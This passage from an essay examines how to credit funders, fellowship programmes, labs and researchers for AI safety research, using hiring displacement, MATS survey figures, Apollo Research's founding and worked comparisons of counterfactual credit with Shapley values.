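Mario Capecchi's career, which Azoulay and colleagues describe, shows that experts can reject a very good idea. In 1980 Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, which aimed to change chosen genes in mammalian cells, was very unlikely to work. The NIH gave him the money but advised him to drop the third project. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. Four years later the reviewers told him they were glad he hadn't followed their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

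Capecchi was a university scientist, so his case is about freedom within a job. It is also a single famous success, and scientists who ignored their reviewers and then lost their funding are rarely written about. Still, it shows that a panel can misjudge a project's value.

A grant may deserve less credit for a great idea than it seems, because somebody else might have had the idea soon afterwards. Suppose the 200 comes from ten years of use, at 20 a year, and another team would have reached the same result two years later. The grant then adds only 40 if the idea works, and its average value falls to 4.9, well below the 13 from the lab job. Something like this happened with sparse autoencoders, since Anthropic published its own results within weeks of the independent paper. A funder who claims that a grant created an idea has to show that nobody else was close to it.

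### Who would have filled the post?

So far, the comparisons have followed one person. But if a lab has one post and two suitable candidates, hiring one shuts out the other, which is called displacement. This matters for the whole field because the candidate who isn't hired may produce much less than they would have in the post.

Suppose our grantee could produce 13 units of research at the lab or 10 on a grant. If she stays independent, another candidate takes the lab job. If she takes the job, that candidate gets neither the job nor a grant.

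| The other candidate | Total if she takes the grant | Total if she takes the job |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 10 + 13 = 23 | 13 + 4 = 17 |
| Weaker | 10 + 9 = 19 | 13 + 3 = 16 |
| Doesn't exist | 10 | 13 |

She does better work at the lab in every row, but the field is better off with her on the grant unless the lab post would otherwise have stayed empty. When the other candidate is equally good, the lab gets equally good work whichever of them it hires. Only the person left outside is affected, by having a grant or not, so the difference of 6 equals the grant effect, Y(grant) − Y(neither).

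Displacement also weakens the case for grants that only bring lab careers forward. If the programmer's early start keeps out an equally good candidate for a year, and that candidate produces nothing in the meantime, the programmer's extra year at the lab adds nothing overall. In the simpler version of that example, the grant's effect drops from 14 to 4. The loss is smaller if the other candidate finds safety work elsewhere without displacing anyone.

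Places for junior researchers are scarce. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 round of MATS and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in 18. Many of those rejected may have been unsuitable, but in its report on the Winter 2023–24 programme, MATS describes the people it only just rejected as generally quite talented. In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Clay found that more than 10% of fellows went on to do another fellowship, which we might expect if there weren't enough jobs for them.

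Senior researchers are in much shorter supply. The hiring managers and research leads who spoke to MATS said there were too few experienced people to supervise all the promising juniors, so organisations looked for people who could work with little supervision. This conflicts with the fund manager's impression at the end of 2024 that employers had become more willing to hire and train juniors. The MATS interviews are newer and cover more employers, but they are also impressions rather than a count of vacancies.

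A senior hire may displace nobody and even make room for juniors. Nanda, for example, can supervise people at Google DeepMind whom the lab might not otherwise have been able to take on. However, some large organisations had enough supervisors to grow but couldn't get approval for more posts, so even a senior hire there could take someone else's place.

Mentoring also takes time from mentors' other work. MATS found that 74% of mentors in the Winter 2023–24 programme would otherwise have spent the time on their existing projects. If a junior researcher's work is worth 4 and the mentor would have produced work worth 5 in the time spent supervising it, the field is worse off that year. It may still gain later if the junior becomes a good researcher or supervisor.

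What a programme or grant gives people also matters. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills can add to the field's research even when the number of jobs is fixed, but a stronger CV or a reference may only change who gets a job, unless it helps the employer choose someone better.

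People who start organisations can avoid displacing other candidates by creating new posts. MATS says around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research. One respondent to the 2024 survey believed Apollo would not exist without the programme. If that is right, the programme's effect includes the work of Apollo staff who never took part in it, minus what they would have done in other jobs.

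Junior jobs may become harder to get. Employers told MATS that they expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, because experienced engineers get more out of AI tools. A beginner who applies for a grant now may have a lower chance of a lab offer than people with similar records had a few years ago. If so, the grantees from 2022 and 2023 who now work at labs will make employment seem a more realistic alternative to a grant than it is for this applicant.

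## Dividing credit among funder, programme, researcher and lab

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, started in 2023. An anonymous respondent to the MATS alumni survey wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, may have been that respondent. He makes nearly the same claim in MATS's short profile of him, *Marius Hobbhahn*. He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the programme let them see one another's work before they had to commit.

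Hobbhahn is well placed to know how the team came together, but even if he is right, Apollo also needed other people and organisations.

### Who else did Apollo need?

In 2022, before Hobbhahn joined MATS, the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,103 for nine months of independent research alongside his PhD. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which has the same grantmaking team, lists the founding of Apollo among the grant's outcomes on its page *Marius Hobbhahn*. That is a weaker claim than Hobbhahn's, since an outcome can follow a grant without depending on it. He already had a good record of publishing alignment research, so he might well have got into MATS without the grant.

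Conjecture has a claim to some of the credit for Apollo Research, though nobody seems to make it. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge wrote Conjecture's interim report on sparse autoencoders, and Apollo's launch announcement listed all three as starting members, though Millidge soon left. According to the announcement, many of the team had worked together before, so some of the trust that Hobbhahn credits to MATS must have come from earlier jobs.

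A new organisation also needs somebody to receive its grants and run its payroll. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, did this for Apollo as its fiscal sponsor. In Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, Apollo's chief operating officer, Chris Akin, says the help let them launch "far more quickly than we could have on our own". Akin's claim is about speed, so Apollo might still have launched without the help, a few months later.

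Apollo launched with starter funding and said it was about $1.4 million short for its first year. According to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research*, it received a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. Apollo had planned to hire only once it closed the gap, so the grant probably mattered more for its growth than for its launch. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and that it had raised money from investors. Those investors can claim part of the credit for its later work.

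None of this contradicts Hobbhahn, since MATS, the starter funders and the founders may all have been necessary. But even if Apollo would not exist without them, some of its work might still have been done. Another group, ARC Evals, was already testing models for dangerous capabilities when Apollo launched, and might have taken on some of the same questions.

### Why true claims add up to too much

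When people say that something wouldn't have happened without them, they are making a claim about counterfactual credit:

counterfactual credit of A = value with everyone − value with everyone except A

If a result worth 100 needed three parties, removing any one of them would have left nothing. Each can truthfully claim credit for all 100, so their claims total 300.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that the mistake is adding the claims together. MATS's claim compares the real world with one in which only MATS is missing, while a funder's claim compares it with one in which only the funder is missing. To find what they achieved together, we have to remove both at once, which gives 100. According to the post, when we imagine one party gone, we should also assume the others do what they would have done in its absence, which may differ from what they actually did.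 If another funder would have stepped in to pay Hobbhahn, the Long-Term Future Fund's claim shrinks.

Correct claims of credit can still lead to bad spending. Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, imagines a donor who gives $1,000 after contact with four organisations, each of which spent $500 to attract such donors. Each organisation reports raising two dollars for each dollar it spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

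A commenter from the careers charity 80,000 Hours replied that this is uncommon in practice. The charity rarely claims more than 30% of the credit for a career change, and usually estimates that it brought the change forward by six months to four years. This is sensible, but it prevents double counting only if the other organisations are equally careful. MATS uses Hobbhahn's statement to recruit applicants without estimating how much later Apollo might otherwise have started.

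Counterfactual credits can also add up to less than the work that was done. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so removing either of them changes almost nothing, and each gets roughly zero credit. Similarly, Anthropic and the outside group published their sparse autoencoder papers almost simultaneously, so neither gets much counterfactual credit for showing that the method works on language models.

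### The same result divided two ways

Suppose a researcher gets a grant from a funder, F, attends a fellowship programme, P, and then joins a lab, L. For now, take the researcher as given and assume that the research would have no value without at least one of the three. These invented figures give the value of the research under each combination of F, P and L.

| Who takes part | Value |
|---|---|
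| Nobody | 0 |
| F | 20 |
| P | 0 |
| L | 40 |
| F and P | 50 |
| F and L | 70 |
| P and L | 50 |
| F, P and L | 100 |

The programme is worth nothing alone, perhaps because the researcher can't afford to continue afterwards, but it makes the grant and the lab job more productive. Counterfactual credit follows from the last four rows:

- F gets 100 − 50 = 50.
- P gets 100 − 70 = 30.
- L gets 100 − 50 = 50.

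These add up to 130, which is 30 more than there is to share.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides credit so that the shares always add up to exactly the total. To calculate it, we suppose the parties join one at a time and credit each with what it adds on arrival. That amount depends on who has already joined, so we average it over every possible order (six for three parties).

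| Order of arrival | Value before F | Value after F | F adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, P, L | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| F, L, P | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| P, F, L | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| L, F, P | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| P, L, F | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| L, P, F | 50 | 100 | 50 |

F's share is (20 + 20 + 50 + 30 + 50 + 50) ÷ 6 = 36.7. The same calculation gives P 16.7 and L 46.7, and the three shares total 100.

It seems odd, though, to divide the credit for a piece of research and give none to the person who did it. Let the researcher, R, be a fourth party without whom every combination is worth zero. The four parties can arrive in 24 orders. In the 12 where F arrives before R, F adds nothing. In the other 12, F adds 20 twice, 30 twice and 50 eight times, so its share is 500 ÷ 24, or about 20.8.

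| Party | Counterfactual credit | Shapley value, researcher taken as given | Shapley value, researcher included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 100 | – | 44.2 |
| Funder | 50 | 36.7 | 20.8 |
| Programme | 30 | 16.7 | 10.8 |
| Lab | 50 | 46.7 | 24.2 |
| Total | 230 | 100 | 100 |

The funder's share has fallen by more than 40%, although the grant and the research are the same. The funder's counterfactual credit is still 50.

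Anyone using Shapley values has to decide who counts as a party, and the mathematics doesn't determine this. In an example from Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019), an Indian state vaccinates three million people and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the state government is one party, the charity's share is 250,000 people. If the government is counted as ten agencies that were all needed, the charity's share drops to about 45,000. Ozzie Gooen, who contributed some puzzles to Sempere's follow-up post, points out that a strict list of parties would also include everybody's parents.

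An AI lab could count as one party, or its interpretability team, its computing team and the board that approved the post could each count as one. If all three were necessary, counting them separately would usually reduce the funder's share.

### The argument over Shapley values

Sempere, who later reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, recommends Shapley values to donors because counterfactual credit can lead them to choose the wrong projects. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15, or each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If both want the most counterfactual credit, they choose the joint project, because each can then claim all 15, even though the separate projects would produce 20 in total. With Shapley values, each gets credit for 7.5 from the joint project or 10 from a separate one, so they choose the separate projects.

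He also argues that the formula isn't arbitrary, because it's the only one with all of these properties:

1. The shares add up to the total.
2. Parties that contribute equally to every combination get equal shares.
3. If we combine two separate projects, each party's share is the sum of its shares in the two.
4. A party that never adds anything gets nothing.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Alice might be deciding after Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project. She can now complete it, for a gain of 15, or fund something else, for a gain of 10. She should complete the joint project, but if she compares her Shapley values, 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the other, she will fund the other. Ord proposed treating decisions that others have already made as part of the background. Alice is then the only party, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual credit.

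Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, worried that treating other people's commitments as fixed invites manipulation. If Bob knows that Alice does this, he can commit early to a project he likes and draw her money away from better ones.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* makes the related point that large funders deal with each other repeatedly and adjust their budgets in response, so their decisions are rarely fully settled. Coefficient Giving's policy on applicants with other support is one example.

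But a discussion under the same post shows that Shapley values can also lead to waste when everyone is still deciding. In one example, three teams can each spend 2 trying to solve a problem. Each has an independent 50% chance of success, and a solution is worth 8 however many teams find it.

| Teams that try | Chance of a solution | Expected value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
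| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

With three teams, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 after costs. Because that is positive, all three go ahead, although one or two teams would have been better. A commenter defending Shapley values replied that the teams should also compare this value with what else they could do with the money. The teams could also talk and agree that one should stay out.

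Sempere later became less enthusiastic about Shapley values. His 2020 post lists reasonable properties they lack, including that credit should reflect effort. Suppose Peter hears about a worthwhile project and phones Anna, who puts in all the $1,000 and 100 hours it needs. Because the project needed both of them, Peter gets half the credit, the same as if he had done half the work. By this reasoning, a programme that introduced a researcher to a lab in one email could earn as much credit as one that trained the researcher for months.

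### Choosing a grant and writing a history

Much of this disagreement goes away once we know what the number is for. In his follow-up, Sempere distinguishes five uses: coordinating with others, giving awards, punishing, creating incentives, and attributing a result to the people responsible for it. He considers Shapley values imperfect for social uses, such as awards.

A funder choosing its next grant needs to know the marginal effect, which is the difference its money would make given what everyone else will do. In the invented example, suppose the programme and the lab will take part whatever happens, and the grant costs 40 in the same units as the research. The grant adds 50, so the funder should make it. If the funder instead compared the cost with its own Shapley value of 36.7, it would decline, and the world would lose a net gain of 10.

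Suppose that all three are still deciding, and that taking part would cost the funder 45, the programme 25 and the lab 48. Each cost is below that party's counterfactual credit, so if each expects the others to join, all three go ahead and spend 118 to produce 100. Each party's cost is above its Shapley value, so comparing the two would have revealed the problem, but so would comparing their total cost with 100. A donor who supports both a fellowship programme and grants for its graduates should compare the total cost with the total value before counting each as a bargain.

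A history of the research, or a prize for it, is meant to describe or reward what people have already done. Counterfactual credit suits this purpose badly, since it would give neither Newton nor Leibniz any credit for calculus, which each invented independently. Shares that add up to the whole are more natural, but Shapley values, which do add up, still give some strange answers. If a lab has one post and three equally good applicants, and a filled post is worth 100, the lab's share is 75 and each applicant's is about 8.3. The two who weren't hired get as much as the one who did the work, because either could have replaced that person. This makes sense as a measure of how scarce the applicants were, but few historians would divide credit this way.

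### How much precision the numbers can bear

Three parties can combine in eight ways, including the one where nobody takes part, and only one of these happens. The values for the other seven had to be invented in the example, and a real evaluator would have to guess them too. Ten organisations could claim a part in Cunningham and colleagues' sparse autoencoder paper, which makes 1,024 combinations.

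Changing one guess can change who gets the most credit. The example assumed that the funder and programme would have produced 50 without the lab. An evaluator who thought more highly of independent research might assume 80, and a sceptic might assume 20.

| Value of F and P without L | Funder | Programme | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31.7 | 11.7 | 56.7 |
| 50 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.7 |
| 80 | 41.7 | 21.7 | 36.7 |

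In the last row, the funder's share overtakes the lab's. The disputed figure is what the researcher would have achieved without ever joining a lab, which is close to what supporters and sceptics of independent research were already arguing about. If they disagree about that figure, they will get different percentages from the formula.

Sempere suggests calculating the shares under several assumptions and averaging them, weighted by how likely each assumption is. That is better than relying on one guess, but the range is worth reporting too, because an average of 36.7 doesn't show how uncertain the inputs were.

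### What researchers and funders can record

Researchers and funders can record who did what, when, and with whose money, without guessing what would have happened otherwise. The grokking paper's contribution statement documents the research well but not the funding. One date on Open Philanthropy's public grant page would probably settle whether its grant to Nanda paid for the discovery or rewarded it afterwards.

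For a paper that someone finished on a grant and posted from a lab, a note like this would be enough:

- The grant paid the author's living costs from January to October.
- The programme provided a mentor and computing power from June to August.
- The author ran the main experiments between March and September.
- The lab employed the author from November and paid for one further experiment and the final edits.

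An evaluator can use these dates to apply whichever attribution rule they prefer. The note is more reliable if it draws on a log that the author kept during the work, because people's memories of who suggested what tend to shift once a paper becomes famous. It doesn't measure the value of each contribution, and ten months of funding may have mattered less than a mentor's advice in one meeting. Co-authors may also negotiate the wording of a contribution statement, as they do the order of names.

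Evaluators can learn about the counterfactual by asking a question that people have some chance of answering. In a comment on Joey's post, one charity evaluator described asking organisations how much credit they deserved for a policy change and getting answers like 40%, which the evaluator couldn't interpret. The evaluator found it more useful to ask when the change would have happened without the organisation. Akin's statement about Rethink Priorities is already nearly in this form. Hobbhahn could estimate how long it would have taken him to find co-founders elsewhere, and a guess of "one to three years, or possibly never" would be more useful to a funder than a percentage.

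A funder can then report a range. In the invented example, F added between 20 and 50 depending on who else was there, so it could say that its grant accounted for between a fifth and half of the result. That is often precise enough for a decision. When Sempere reviewed the grant to Robert Miles in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, he noticed that Miles also received about $12,000 a year from viewers, so the fund's share of the credit was lower than it first seemed. He had put the cost at about 7 cents a view, and he observed that even 30 cents would be cheap, without calculating the exact share.
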